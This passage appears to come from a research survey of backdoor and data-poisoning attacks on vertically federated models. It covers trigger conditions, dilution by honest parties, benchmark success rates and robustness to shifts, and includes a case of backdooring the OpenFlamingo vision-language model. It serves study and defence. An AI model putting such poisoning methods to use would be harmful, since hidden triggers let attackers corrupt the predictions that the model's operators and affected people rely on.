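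Low training error does not by itself guarantee that a backdoor works, because a model can fit every poisoned airplane and still label triggered dogs "dog". Yu and colleagues prove that it does under three conditions. Below, $F$ is the poisoned network, $G$ is a network trained on clean data, and $F_t$ and $G_t$ are the probabilities they give to the target label.

One condition is that the trigger stops the clean network from recognizing the target class. For samples whose true label is the target label, the average of $G_t(x+T(x))$ must be at most a small number $\epsilon$. If the target label is "airplane", a network that labels triggered airplanes correctly must then have learned something from the poisoning, because their ordinary features are no longer enough. If the condition fails, the model can label poisoned airplanes "airplane" with or without the trigger, and the trigger may have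 little effect on dogs in either the training or the test set.

The trigger must also have a similar distribution on target and non-target samples. For any set $A$ of possible trigger patterns,

$$\Pr\big(T(x) \in A \mid y \neq y_t\big) \le \lambda \Pr\big(T(x) \in A \mid y = y_t\big)$$

where $\lambda$ should be close to 1. A trigger that is identical on every sample has a $\lambda$ of exactly 1. If dogs receive patterns that airplanes never had in training, no finite $\lambda$ satisfies the condition, and the theorem guarantees nothing. The sign of this failure would be a trigger that does not work on a dog until researchers replace it with a pattern made for an airplane.

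This condition probably holds for VILLAIN, whose pattern is nearly the same on every sample, and for BASL as originally described, so a violation is unlikely to explain their failures. A violation is more plausible for BadVFL, which chooses where to put the trigger based on its effect on the classification loss. If that position differs between airplanes and dogs, the model may learn the trigger in one position and be tested with it in another.

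The remaining condition concerns the sample around the trigger. Poisoning changes the target label's probability from $G_t$ to $F_t$, and this change must be about the same for the trigger alone as for the trigger added to a sample:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\Big|\,(F_t-G_t)\big(T(x)\big) - (F_t-G_t)\big(x+T(x)\big)\Big| \le \tau$$

where $\tau$ should be small. If this fails, the trigger might produce the target label on an empty background but not on a photograph of a dog. The nonlinear model described earlier, which responds to the trigger only when airplane features are also present, is an example.

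When $\epsilon$ and $\tau$ are small and $\lambda$ is close to 1, the bound on the trigger's failure rate depends mainly on the training loss divided by $\alpha$ and on terms that shrink as the training set grows. If the attacker poisons a tenth of the target class, a training loss of 0.01 enters the bound as 0.1. Yu and colleagues stress that the loss itself must be low and that classifying the poisoned data correctly is not sufficient, so an rBIR above 99 percent is not enough for the theorem to apply.

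The theorem assumes that training and test samples come from the same distribution, which is roughly true when researchers split one collection of photographs at random. If any of the three conditions then failed, the failure would affect dog photographs in both the training and test sets. Only the theorem's terms for limited training data allow for a gap between the two sets.

Experiments by Yu and colleagues show that the conditions are sufficient but not necessary. They poisoned 1 percent of CIFAR-10 and trained ResNet-18 on it. Their success rate included images already in the target class, so a useless trigger would score about 10 percent. One trigger, a pattern of random noise identical on every image, succeeded only 12 percent of the time, although its $\lambda$ was 1. At twice the strength, the same kind of trigger succeeded 99 percent of the time. They measured how well a trigger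 hides the true class by the clean network's loss on triggered images, which rose from 2.4 to 6.3 at the higher strength.

Another trigger, calculated separately for each image, differed greatly between images but still reached 80 percent attack success at the higher strength. Similar triggers on target and non-target samples are therefore neither enough for success nor strictly required.

In a vertical system, it is especially hard for the trigger to meet the condition of hiding the target class. The attacker can alter only its own part of an airplane image, and a clean model may still recognise the airplane from the honest parties' embeddings. The theorem also assumes that every poisoned sample belongs to the target class, so it doesn't cover samples whose class the attacker guessed wrongly. It therefore gives little reason to expect a clean-label trigger to work in the systems with four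 passive parties that Liu and colleagues tested, even without any shift between training and test data.

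## How much depends on the other parties and the training setup?

Even a trigger the model has learned can fail if the honest parties' evidence for the true label outweighs it. Liu and colleagues give this dilution as one of four explanations for the failures with four passive parties. But the number of parties cannot be the whole explanation, because other researchers have reported high success with four, eight or ten parties and near-total failure with only two.

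### Dilution as a sum

When the top model is linear and the active party concatenates the embeddings, each weight multiplies a number from only one party. The margin, which is the true label's lead over the target label, is then a sum with one contribution from each of the *K* parties:

$$m = m_1 + m_2 + \ldots + m_K$$

A trigger with gain $g$ makes the target label score higher than the true label when $g$ exceeds the margin $m$. If every party's features favour the true label by a similar amount, $m$ grows in proportion to the number of parties, $K$, while $g$ stays the same.

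Suppose the contributions vary independently, each with a mean and standard deviation of 1, and the gain is 3. The number of parties includes the attacker, which adds the trigger to its ordinary embedding.

| Parties | Mean margin | Target label without the trigger | Target label with the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 15.9% | 97.7% |
| 2 | 2 | 7.9% | 76.0% |
| 4 | 4 | 2.3% | 30.9% |
| 8 | 8 | 0.2% | 3.9% |

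The rate without the trigger also falls, because the extra evidence makes the model more accurate. The trigger's own effect drops from 82 percentage points with one party to less than 4 with eight.

This example assumes that each new party brings new features. Most experiments instead cut the same images into more pieces, so the total evidence for the true label, $M$, may stay about the same. A trigger like VILLAIN's, which the attacker adds to its ordinary embedding, then has to outweigh $M$ however many pieces there are. A trigger that replaces the embedding, as in BASL, also removes the attacker's own evidence, which leaves

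$$M\left(1 - \frac{1}{K}\right)$$

The evidence that the trigger must outweigh is half of $M$ with two parties, three quarters with four and fifteen sixteenths with sixteen. Adding more parties to a two-party setup therefore less than doubles this evidence. If the attack's success collapses when parties are added, the gain has probably shrunk as well.

During training, honest parties can reduce the benefit of learning the trigger. If their pieces of a poisoned photograph are enough for the model to recognise the airplane, learning the trigger adds little. In clean-label poisoning, dilution is therefore part of the reason the model never learns some triggers properly.

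Dilution should weaken the trigger about as much on training photographs of dogs as on test photographs. The trigger generalisation gap should therefore be small, unlike the gap expected from a training-test shift.

The triggerless attack has no trigger for the model to learn poorly, so its results give some idea of how fast one party's influence declines as more parties join. On MNIST, its mASR fell from 100 percent with one passive party to 71 percent with 28. On CINIC-10, it fell from 100 percent to 54 percent with 32 passive parties. The decline is slow, but the attack multiplies the attacker's embedding to offset the honest parties' influence. The three older methods may not do this to the same extent.

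### Parties with unequal information

The sum depends on how much each party contributes, so the number of parties can be a poor guide to its size. In the insurance example, suppose that the true label is "high risk" and the attacker wants "low risk". The healthcare centre's records contribute 3 to the margin, and the wearable company's data contribute 0.5. If the wearable company attacks with a gain of 2, the healthcare centre's contribution alone defeats it. If the healthcare centre attacks with the same gain and replaces its own embedding, it has only 0.5 to overcome. Six more companies that contribute 0.2 each would raise this to 1.7, which is still less than 2.

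Two studies of other single-party attacks show why researchers should separate the number of parties from the attacker's share of the features. *ADI* (2022) studies inputs from one party that dominate the prediction whatever the others send. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, success was substantially lower with three and five participants when the features were evenly divided and the attacker could change its input only within limits. The even split for MNIST used pieces of different widths because the edges of a digit image are mostly blank. With five participants, the two at the edges had eight pixel columns each and the three in the middle had four each. Information is spread unevenly across the image, so an attacker with a quarter of the pixels can have much less than a quarter of the information.

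*Hijack Vertical Federated Learning Models As One Party* (2022) instead keeps the attacker's share at 10 percent of the features. The honest party has the other 90 percent when there are two parties, and each party has 10 percent when there are ten. The attack became more successful as parties were added, which the paper explains by the fact that no honest party dominated the prediction any longer.

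The simple sum does not predict this increase, since the honest parties have 90 percent of the features in both cases. A likely reason is that a bottom model with most of an image can combine distant parts of it, such as a dog's head and tail, before it produces an embedding. When nine bottom models each have a small piece, only the top model can combine those parts, so the honest parties' combined evidence may be weaker. Adding honest parties weakens an attacker's influence when it reduces the attacker's share of useful information, but it can help the attacker when it only splits the same honest features among more parties.

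### Conflicting results with several parties

Naseri and colleagues tested BadVFL with four to ten participants, including one attacker. They report attack success rates of 74 percent with eight participants on CIFAR-100, a collection of photographs in 100 classes, and 77 percent with ten participants on CIFAR-10. They give contradictory conclusions about whether adding participants reduces the attack's success.

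Their figures support the second conclusion. With two participants, the corresponding rates were 81 percent on CIFAR-100 and 89 percent on CIFAR-10. In the larger systems, success was 7 and 12 points lower, respectively, even though the attacker poisoned 20 percent of the target class instead of 10 percent and training lasted longer. Without these changes, the fall might have been larger.

*Backdoor Attack on Vertical Federated Graph Neural Network Learning* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports an even smaller decline. Graph neural networks classify items in a network, called nodes, using the features of each node and its neighbours. The attack, BVG, had a success rate above 99 percent with two participants and a slightly lower rate with three and four. The researchers tentatively attribute the drop to dilution. The participant with the labels also has features in this system, so the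 attacker's share fell from a half to a quarter. The attacker's share was also roughly a quarter in the four-party image experiments of Liu and colleagues, where no trigger had an average mASR above 12 percent.

The three studies differ in much more than the number of parties.

| | Naseri and colleagues | Yang and colleagues | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Photographs | Graphs with 3 or 7 classes | Small images; Criteo |
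| Feature split | Vertical strips of each image | Equal shares of features and edges | Random sampling along columns |
| Bottom model | ResNet-18 | Two-layer graph network | One layer, or four convolutional layers |
| Labelled samples known to the attacker | 40 for CIFAR-10, 400 for CIFAR-100 | Four target nodes | One per class |
| Poisoned samples | 20% of the target class | The four known nodes | No share given in the setup |

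Label knowledge is probably the most important difference. A BVG attacker poisons only nodes it knows have the target label, so it makes no wrong guesses. Naseri and colleagues estimate that a BadVFL attacker needs to infer about 60 percent of the labels correctly. In Liu and colleagues' tests on photographs, the rate was about 20 percent.

The attack can still work when inference accuracy is below 60 percent. In a two-party test on CIFAR-10, Naseri and colleagues gave the attacker labelled examples of only four of the ten classes. The attacker's overall inference accuracy was 34 percent, but the attack succeeded 84 percent of the time because the attacker only has to recognise the source and target classes.

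The choice of classes also made the multi-party BadVFL tests easier. The attacker chose the two classes whose embeddings were closest together. In the two-party experiments, these were dogs and cats on CIFAR-10, and bees and beetles on CIFAR-100. When the true class resembles the target, the margin is smaller and a weaker trigger can overcome it. In the two-party setting with 5 percent of the target class poisoned, choosing similar classes raised the attack's success rate on CIFAR-10 from 72 to 84 percent.

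The attacks also make the model rely on the trigger in different ways. Besides adding a trigger pattern, the original BadVFL changes some training images of the target class so that their embeddings resemble those of source images with the trigger. This should reduce the competition from ordinary features that weakens clean-label poisoning. BVG adjusts its trigger during training, using the gradients it receives. Liu and colleagues describe their BadVFL baseline only as putting cross-shaped triggers in the most influential features, so it may have been a simpler attack than the original.

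VILLAIN allows a closer comparison because several groups have tested it on CIFAR-10. *Cooperative Decentralized Backdoor Attacks on Vertical Federated Learning* (Lee, Fang and colleagues, 2025) adapted it for a system in which five of the ten parties with features were attackers working together.

| Test of VILLAIN | Attackers | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues | 1 of 2 | 98.7% |
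| Bai and colleagues | 1 of 4 | 98.6% |
| Lee and colleagues | 5 of 10 | 67.1% |
| Zhao and colleagues | 1 of 2 | 10.0% |
| Liu and colleagues | 1 of 4 | 7.9% |

Attack success ranged from 10 to 99 percent when attackers were half the parties, and from 8 to 99 percent when they were a quarter. The studies measure success somewhat differently, but not enough to explain gaps of 90 points. Something other than the attackers' share must explain most of the variation.

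*VFLIP* (Cho, Han and colleagues, 2024) adds to the evidence that a trigger can still work with four parties. The paper tests a defence, mainly with four participants and one attacker. Before the defence was applied, VILLAIN and the BadVFL attack by Xuan and colleagues succeeded 84.4 percent of the time on average. The threat model includes attackers who know the training labels, which could be one reason the attacks worked when Liu and colleagues found almost no success.

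The round in which poisoning starts can also change a backdoor's success rate by as much as the difference usually blamed on extra parties. BadVFL spends the first part of training guessing labels and the rest poisoning. In Naseri and colleagues' 100-round, two-party CIFAR-10 tests, the success rate was 35 percent when poisoning began after round 10, 85 percent after round 60 and 37 percent after round 90. The label guesses were still poor at round 10, and starting after round 90 left too little training for the model to learn the trigger. Accurate guessing takes longer with more parties, so researchers who use the same starting round for every system could mistake bad timing for dilution.

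An attack's success can also depend on the attacker's known sample. Lee and colleagues report a success rate of 36.5 percent, with a spread of ±35.8, for the BadVFL attack. Their description of how it compares gradients fits the version by Xuan and colleagues. They explain that some runs failed because the attack began from a poorly chosen known sample. Such failures would occur with any number of honest parties.

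### Nine attacks under one setup

Comparisons between papers mix all these differences together. To remove some of them, Zhao and colleagues built BVBench, a benchmark published in August 2026 that runs nine attacks in a common training environment. Each model trains for 50 passes through the data with the same learning rate and the same optimiser, the procedure that turns gradients into parameter changes. The bottom and top models are the same for all attacks on a given dataset.

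BVBench also has five datasets whose features divide more naturally between organisations than those of CIFAR-10. The next table gives each attack's success rate in percent. The row for a useless trigger lists $1/C$, where $C$ is the number of classes.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | Satellite | KUHAR | PTB-XL | Vehicle | NUSWIDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parties | 2 | 16 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Useless trigger | 10.0 | 25.0 | 5.6 | 20.0 | 33.3 | 50.0 |
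| **Trigger in the embedding** | | | | | | |
| BASL | 88.0 | 100.0 | 72.1 | 98.8 | 87.6 | 82.0 |
| LMP | 92.0 | 69.4 | 36.4 | 58.3 | 96.2 | 100.0 |
| PMP | 49.6 | 29.8 | 42.5 | 32.9 | 90.6 | 94.3 |
| HijackVFL | 64.1 | 38.9 | 7.8 | 28.8 | 89.6 | 96.3 |
| VILLAIN | 10.0 | 15.1 | 0.0 | 26.3 | 40.9 | 55.3 |
| **Trigger in the raw input** | | | | | | |
| BadVFL (Naseri and colleagues) | 15.5 | 7.9 | 5.3 | 20.4 | 36.6 | 49.9 |
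| BadVFL* (Xuan and colleagues) | 57.2 | 26.2 | 6.8 | 73.6 | 93.3 | 99.2 |
| LFBA | 26.3 | 21.1 | 7.9 | 78.4 | 95.1 | 98.4 |
| BAEVFL | 68.1 | 27.5 | 5.6 | 27.9 | 33.3 | 70.0 |

HijackVFL is the attack from *Hijack Vertical Federated Learning Models As One Party*, and LFBA is the label-free attack by Shen and colleagues. LMP and PMP both come from a 2025 paper on manipulating embeddings.

Many high percentages in the table overstate how well the attacks worked. For example, BadVFL by Naseri and colleagues scored 37 percent on Vehicle, only three points more than a useless trigger would. On Satellite, BadVFL and VILLAIN both scored well below a useless trigger, perhaps because the attacker had put the trigger mostly on samples of other classes.

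Poisoning can damage the model even when the trigger fails. With VILLAIN, the main-task score on KUHAR fell from 62.9 to 12.4, but the trigger almost never produced the target label.

BASL's 100 percent success rate on Satellite is the most important result for dilution. The attacker was one of sixteen parties and supplied only 6.25 percent of the top model's input, so a small share does not by itself make an embedding trigger fail. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, the same method had almost no success on images with four passive parties and the attacker supplying a quarter of the input. Zhao and colleagues also varied the number of parties on Satellite from two to sixteen and found that it strongly affected success rates, so the other parties do matter to many attacks.

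On NUSWIDE, two attackers with the same target label were more successful than one, while two with different targets interfered with each other. This is expected when the parties' contributions are summed, because triggers for the same label add to its score and triggers for different labels compete. Naseri and colleagues found a much smaller benefit when they split one trigger of fixed size between two attackers among ten participants. The attack succeeded 78 percent of the time, compared with 77 percent for one attacker using the whole trigger.

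Zhao and colleagues tested how much label knowledge matters by giving the LFBA attack labels of controlled quality. On Vehicle, lowering label quality by 20 percent reduced the attack's success by more than 25 percent. On Satellite, the attack failed completely even with the true labels. Wrong guesses can therefore weaken an attack that would otherwise work, but correct labels do not guarantee that the model will learn the trigger.

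On PTB-XL, LFBA's label guesses were poor, yet its success rate was 78 percent. The benchmark's measure of label inference averages over all classes, so it could be low even if the attacker identified enough samples of the target class. The size of that class may also matter, as it did on Satellite.

### How training settings can change the result

Zhao and colleagues report that small changes in model depth or optimiser can greatly affect attacks, although they give no figures for changing either one alone. These settings vary considerably between experiments. In the original VILLAIN experiments, Bai and colleagues used a three-layer top model and a VGG16 bottom model. They trained with stochastic gradient descent, which applies one learning rate to all parameters, at a rate of 0.01. For CIFAR-10, BVBench uses a two-layer top model, ResNet-18 and a learning rate of 0.001 with Adam, which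 adapts the step size for each parameter.

Any of these changes could have contributed to VILLAIN's fall from almost 99 percent to 10 percent with two parties. But a change of optimiser does not consistently predict which attacks fail. The original experiments on BASL and LFBA already used Adam with the same learning rate as BVBench, yet BASL scored 88 percent on CIFAR-10 and LFBA only 26 percent. The original experiments on BAEVFL and VILLAIN used stochastic gradient descent, and these attacks scored 68 and 10 percent.

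One way the optimiser could affect some attacks much more than others is through label inference. Gradients reveal labels early in training, while embeddings reveal them only later, and changing the optimiser or learning rate can shift both periods. An attack that starts guessing labels at a fixed time may then choose many wrong samples, even if its trigger would work with better labels. Researchers could test this by giving VILLAIN the true labels and changing one setting at a time.

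Limited tuning may also explain why some attacks fail. Zhao and colleagues kept the attacks' published settings where they could and searched for missing ones on CIFAR-10, then used the same settings on every dataset. This is a fair test for a defender who wants to know how an attack performs on an unfamiliar task, but it may understate what the attack could achieve after tuning. They also had to rebuild some attacks that had no public code, so low scores for these attacks may partly reflect differences from the original implementations.

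### Triggers that pass through a bottom model

On Satellite, triggers in the embedding tended to do better than triggers in the raw input, whether there were two parties or sixteen. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the bottom model weakens an input trigger before it reaches the top model. If $\delta$ is a small change to the attacker's features $x$, the resulting change in the embedding is approximately

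$$f(x+\delta) - f(x) \approx J\delta$$

where the matrix $J$ gives the sensitivity of each number in the embedding to each input feature. If the bottom model responds weakly to the trigger, $J\delta$ is small. For example, half of a CIFAR-10 photograph has 512 pixels, and a five-by-five patch covers 25 of them. If a layer averaged the brightness of the whole half, making the patch brighter by 1 would change the average by only 0.05. An attacker who adds a pattern to the embedding avoids this loss.

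Real bottom models do more than average their inputs, and an attacker's bottom model can learn to preserve a trigger that helps the prediction. In clean-label poisoning, however, it may keep suppressing the trigger because the top model never learned to depend on that trigger.

The benchmark results only partly support this explanation. On Satellite, the five embedding attacks averaged 51 percent, while the four input attacks averaged 21 percent, which is less than a useless trigger would score. But on PTB-XL, Vehicle and NUSWIDE, LFBA and the BadVFL attack by Xuan and colleagues each beat all but one of the embedding attacks. Depth might explain the difference, since Satellite uses the deep ResNet-18 as its bottom model, while Vehicle and NUSWIDE use three-layer networks. KUHAR is an exception. It uses the same kind of three-layer network as Vehicle, yet all four input attacks were close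 to useless there. VILLAIN's failures also need another explanation, since its trigger never passes through the bottom model.

*On Feasibility of Server-side Backdoor Attacks on Split Learning* (Tajalli, Ersoy and Picek, 2023), an earlier study in a different setting, shows how much the layers before the split can matter. In split learning, each client runs the first layers of a network and a server runs the rest. In the systems studied, clients hold different samples and are all honest. The attacker controls the server and knows the labels but cannot add a trigger to the clients' data.

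In the more successful of Tajalli and colleagues' two methods, the server secretly trains a surrogate client on images that carry the trigger. It combines the surrogate's loss with an honest client's loss and sends the resulting gradients to both. The researchers tested three networks on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, with one to seven honest clients, and split each network at three depths. Their trigger was a large patch, eight by eight pixels.

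The attack's best success rate on MNIST was 100 percent, but it had little success in most other cases, especially when the clients ran more layers. On CIFAR-10, it reached 78.7 percent with a network called StripNet at the earliest split point, but most other results were poor. Some attacks failed even when the poisoned samples had 96 percent of the weight in the combined loss. The second method, which used another neural network to alter the clients' outputs, had almost no success on any dataset.

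Tajalli and colleagues tested several explanations for the exception on MNIST. Reducing MNIST's training set to 10,000 samples did not weaken the attack, and reducing Fashion-MNIST to five classes did not make the attack work there. On ten classes of handwritten letters, it worked about as well as on MNIST. They conclude that, with such simple images, a few client layers preserve enough of the trigger for the server's part of the network to detect it, even though the honest clients never trained on it.

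In this case, training and test embeddings can differ in a way that defeats the trigger. The server learns the trigger from the surrogate's embeddings, but at test time the triggered image passes through an honest client's layers, which have different parameters. The difference comes from using two bottom models, not from new data. In a vertical system, a dishonest passive party uses its own bottom model both to plant an input trigger and to activate it, so this mismatch does not arise unless the model changes after the poisoning.

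## Do backdoors survive when the data, the trigger or the model changes?

Several studies have changed the data, the trigger or the model and measured whether a backdoor still worked. Most trained a single model centrally and let the attacker relabel the poisoned samples. In these setups, no honest participants diluted the trigger, and the new labels trained the model to rely on it. The experiments therefore give a rough idea of how large a change must be to break a backdoor that a model has already learned.

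### Changed data

In *Efficient Backdoor Attacks for Deep Neural Networks in Real-World Scenarios*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2023) trained and tested an image classifier on CIFAR-10, but took some or all of the poisoned training images from ImageNet. Both collections contain cars, for example, but the photographs differ in their statistics. All three triggers they tried became less successful as a smaller share of the poisoned images came from CIFAR-10.

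They attribute this to entanglement between the trigger and the rest of the image. A network uses every feature that helps it fit the training data, so it learns to recognise a poisoned image partly from the trigger and partly from the rest of the image. If the rest of the image changes at test time, the network loses some of the features it relied on to give the target label.

Results for two of their triggers support this explanation. BadNets is a patch of two by two pixels, and Blended is an ordinary picture laid faintly over the whole image. They worked about equally well when the attacker could poison any CIFAR-10 image, but BadNets worked much better than Blended when the attacker could access only part of the data. The Blended picture has features like those of any other photograph, so a network may find it harder to separate from the image underneath.

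Li, Sun and colleagues also took all the poisoned images from a single class and relabelled them. On CIFAR-10, the resulting class mismatch between poisoned training images and triggered test images weakened the attacks more than taking all the poisoned images from a different dataset, ImageNet. They suggest this happened because the poisoned images from one class were too alike.

This effect was large in their tests on aerial photographs with 21 kinds of land use. When the poisoned images came from all classes, BadNets succeeded 91.6 percent of the time and Blended 79.8 percent. When the poisoned images came from a single class, the rates were 69.2 and 32.9 percent.

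At the same poisoning rate, attacks did worst when all the poisoned samples came from the target class and kept their original labels. This is clean-label poisoning, the only kind a dishonest passive party can use. The ordinary features of the class compete with the trigger, as they did in the vertical systems that Xuan and colleagues tested. When Li, Sun and colleagues suppressed those features in the poisoned images, the success rate of BadNets rose by 187 percent in one CIFAR-100 test.

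Experiments on vertical federated learning usually draw the poisoned and clean samples from the same training set. This avoids the mismatch between ImageNet and CIFAR-10 but leaves the class mismatch, which was the more harmful of the two.

In *Revisiting Backdoor Attacks against Large Vision-Language Models from Domain Shift*, Liang, Liang and colleagues (2024) changed the whole training set instead of only the poisoned part. They fine-tuned OpenFlamingo, a model that takes images and text as input, to describe pictures. The trigger was meant to make it answer "banana", which it would rarely do otherwise.

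The first tests used small shifts between training and test images. The training images closely resembled those in COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, and the test images came from either COCO or Flickr30K, a slightly different collection. The Blended attack succeeded 97.62 percent of the time on COCO and 99.50 percent on Flickr30K, so the change of collection did not weaken the attack.

To create a larger shift, they used an image generator to redraw the training images in an Expressionist or Realist style and left the test photographs unchanged. The attacker poisoned 5 percent of the training data. The next table gives success rates on COCO, in percent.

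| Trigger | Form | Expressionist training images | Realist training images |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | Small patch | 7.68 | 14.32 |
| Blended | Faint picture over the whole image | 99.20 | 98.42 |
| LowFrequency | Change to the image's low frequencies | 51.48 | 1.00 |
| WaNet | Slight warping of the image | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| InputAware | Pattern generated for each image | 32.70 | 7.50 |
| DualKey | Pattern fitted to the model and the target text | 97.36 | 39.94 |

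WaNet and InputAware were weaker than the other triggers even without the change of style, so the shift does not explain all of their failures. BadNets, however, had worked well without the change. Liang and colleagues give it a generalisation score of 0.08 for the Expressionist images. The printed formula for this score would give a perfect score of 1 whenever success fell, so its sign is probably reversed. If the score is the success rate with the shift divided by the rate without it, BadNets succeeded about 96 percent of the time without the shift.

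BadNets was more robust to changed data than Blended in the classifier that Li, Sun and colleagues tested, but less robust in the study of OpenFlamingo. Robustness therefore depends on the model and the kind of shift as well as on the trigger.

BadNets also failed only when almost all the training images had a different style from the test images. Its success rate generally stayed high when up to 90 percent of the training images were redrawn. This kind of failure is unlikely in an experiment that splits one collection into training and test images, because both sets already share the same style.

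### How a backdoor can outlast accuracy

A change in data can harm a model's ordinary performance much more than its backdoor. With Expressionist training images and the Blended trigger, OpenFlamingo's caption quality score was 83.3 on COCO and 40.6 on Flickr30K, while the trigger succeeded about 99 percent of the time on both. The two caption scores are not strictly comparable because each dataset has its own reference captions.

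The BadNets trigger, by contrast, succeeded less than 8 percent of the time, although the model poisoned with it scored 83.0 for its descriptions of COCO images, about the same as the model poisoned with Blended.

To describe a photograph, a model must recognise many features, any of which a shift can disturb, but a backdoor only requires it to recognise the trigger. In the margin model, if a shift makes dogs harder to recognise and leaves the trigger's gain unchanged, the backdoor can succeed more often as accuracy falls.

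This breaks down if the model's response to the trigger depends on the rest of the image. Liang and colleagues suggest that BadNets failed because the model had not learned to separate the patch from the style of the images around it. Attention maps showed that the model attended to the patch but relied more on the surroundings.

If an insurer uses vertical federated learning, new applicants might differ enough from past customers to make the model's predictions worse while a backdoor still works. An attacker who adds the trigger to the embedding controls the trigger's exact form, so the shift could affect only the other values in the embedding and the top model's response. The insurer could not tell from poor accuracy on new customers whether the backdoor had failed too.

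### A trigger that moves or fades

Many attacks use a static trigger, which has the same appearance and position in every training and test image. In *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack*, Li, Zhai and colleagues (2020) tested slightly altered triggers at test time. They trained classifiers on CIFAR-10 with a black and grey three-by-three-pixel square in the bottom right corner. The original trigger succeeded on 100 percent of non-target test images. Moving it by two or three pixels, less than a tenth of the image's width, reduced this to below 50 percent.

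Making the grey pixels darker also reduced the success rate sharply, but making them brighter did not lower it. The margin model predicts this asymmetry because a trigger's gain increases with its strength. It also suggests that position matters because a trigger in a new place acts on different inputs, to which the trained model may not have learned to respond.

Mirroring the test images before classification gave even clearer results.

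| Attack | Network | Original images | Mirrored images |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | VGG-19 | 100% | 1.1% |
| BadNets | ResNet-34 | 100% | 0.8% |
| Blended | VGG-19 | 100% | 0.9% |
| Blended | ResNet-34 | 100% | 0.8% |
| Label-consistent | VGG-19 | 95.6% | 95.7% |
| Label-consistent | ResNet-34 | 98.7% | 98.8% |

The label-consistent attack, a form of clean-label poisoning, may have survived mirroring because its trigger looks much the same when flipped. Shrinking the image and adding a border, which also moves the trigger, cut the attack's success rate to less than 5 percent. Mirroring reduced accuracy on ordinary images by less than one percentage point in every case, although two of the three backdoors did not survive it.

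The backdoor was fragile partly because the triggers in training varied so little. When Li, Zhai and colleagues varied the position and size of the poisoned images during training, the backdoor survived changes at test time much better. This matters for a horizontal federated system that recognises street signs, because cameras capture a sticker from different distances and angles.

A shifted or faded trigger matters much less when an attacker in a vertical system writes the trigger directly into the embedding, as in VILLAIN and BASL, so it is an unlikely reason for those attacks' failures. It could still explain BadVFL's failures, because the position of its trigger can differ between images.

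### Triggers that were absent from training

A backdoor can also respond to triggers that were not used in training. In *Lilith* (July 2026), Feng, Su and colleagues poisoned models with one trigger and tested them with a family of different ones. They selected the family using a separate model, without access to the model under attack. In their main experiments, they relabelled the poisoned images.

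They measure the result with what they also call a trigger generalisation gap:

$$\text{TGG} = \max\big(0,\ \text{ASR}_{\text{trained}} - \text{ASR}_{\text{unseen}}\big)$$

Here $\text{ASR}_{\text{trained}}$ is the success rate of the trigger used in training, and $\text{ASR}_{\text{unseen}}$ is the average success rate of the unseen triggers. Both rates come from test images, so this new gap measures the effect of changing the trigger, while the gap defined earlier with the eight rates measures the effect of moving from training to test data. A small value of this new gap is meaningful only if the trained trigger works. Rates of 5 and 4 percent would give a gap of one point, although both triggers had failed.

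Feng and colleagues tested five image datasets and five network designs. When they poisoned 1 percent of the training data, unseen triggers succeeded between 92.9 and 99.9 percent of the time, always within 3.5 percentage points of the trained trigger. Across all 75 combinations of dataset, network and poisoning rate (0.5, 1 or 5 percent), the largest gap was 5.4 points.

These results apply to carefully selected triggers. Most of the older attacks in the comparison lost more of their success when the test trigger changed. Another test on CIFAR-10 shows how much the selection mattered.

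| Test triggers | Success rate | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| The trained trigger | 99.5% | – |
| Variants produced by a trained generator | 97.1% | 2.4 points |
| Random variants, selected for similar embeddings | 93.5% | 6.0 points |
| Random variants, unselected | 75.0% | 24.5 points |
| Variants outside the permitted range of patterns | 10.1% | 89.4 points |

The last group almost certainly had no effect. Its score of 10.1 percent, with a spread of 0.1, is what a useless trigger would score with an accurate ten-class model if the count included images from all ten classes. The definition Feng and colleagues give excludes images of the target class, which should lower that score to about 1 percent.

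### The geometric condition

Feng and colleagues explain their results by where triggered images fall in the model's embedding space. Successful poisoning clusters images with the trained trigger in a region where the target label scores highest. An unseen trigger works if it moves images into the same region.

Let $\gamma$ be the target label's lead in score over the next label at the centre, in embedding space, of the images with the trained trigger. Suppose moving one unit in this space changes any label's score by at most $L$. The target's score can fall by $L$ while a rival's rises by $L$, so the lead shrinks by at most $2L$ per unit. The target label therefore keeps its lead within $\gamma/(2L)$ of the centre.

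Images with an unseen trigger have a centre of their own, at distance $a$ from the first one. Let $r$ be the radius around this second centre that contains a chosen share of those images, such as 95 percent. The unseen trigger succeeds on at least that share if

$$a + r < \frac{\gamma}{2L}$$

Feng and colleagues call the left side the reach of the trigger and the right side the clearance of the trained trigger. If $\gamma$ is 6 and $L$ is 1, the clearance is 3. A trigger with $a = 1$ and $r = 1.5$ has a reach of 2.5, so it is guaranteed to work on 95 percent of the images. With $a = 2$, the reach is 3.5 and the guarantee no longer holds, although the trigger may still work. The two triggers need not look alike, because only the distances between embeddings matter.

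The same reasoning applies if the trigger stays the same and the images change. Then $a$ is the distance between the centres of the triggered training and test images. The condition does not include the size of the change that the trigger makes, although Liu and colleagues suggest comparing such a shift with it. A shift could be much larger than that change and still leave the backdoor intact if the target label had a large enough lead.

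The condition is harder to meet in a vertical system because the attacker controls only part of the combined embedding. Even if it sends the same vector for every sample, the honest parties' embeddings of dogs, ships and frogs remain far apart, which increases $r$. Clean-label poisoning also does little to train the model to place triggered dogs in the airplane region. For those images, the target label's lead $\gamma$ may be negative, in which case no shift is small enough to meet the condition.

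### Triggers fitted to an unfinished model

A dishonest passive party can use the gradients it receives to design a trigger, a change to its features that would push predictions towards the target label. It receives gradients only during training, so it has to fit the trigger to a model that is still changing. The trigger must then work on the finished model, whose parameters may be quite different.

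*Universal Adversarial Backdoor Attacks to Fool Vertical Federated Learning in Cloud-Edge Collaboration* (Chen, Du and colleagues, 2023) tested this on two sets of loan records. LendingClub has about 108,000 records and Zhongyuan has 10,000, and both have two classes of unequal size. The attacker had about half of the features, and the active party had the rest and the labels. The attacker poisoned only one of the 100 passes through the training data, during which it fitted a single trigger for all customers and exposed the model to it.

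Chen and colleagues report how often the poisoned model gave the target label to test samples from other classes, both with and without the trigger, so readers can calculate the trigger's effect.

| Dataset | Target label | Without the trigger | With the trigger | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LendingClub | Common class | 32.02% | 99.49% | 67.47 points |
| LendingClub | Rare class | 0.04% | 99.25% | 99.21 points |
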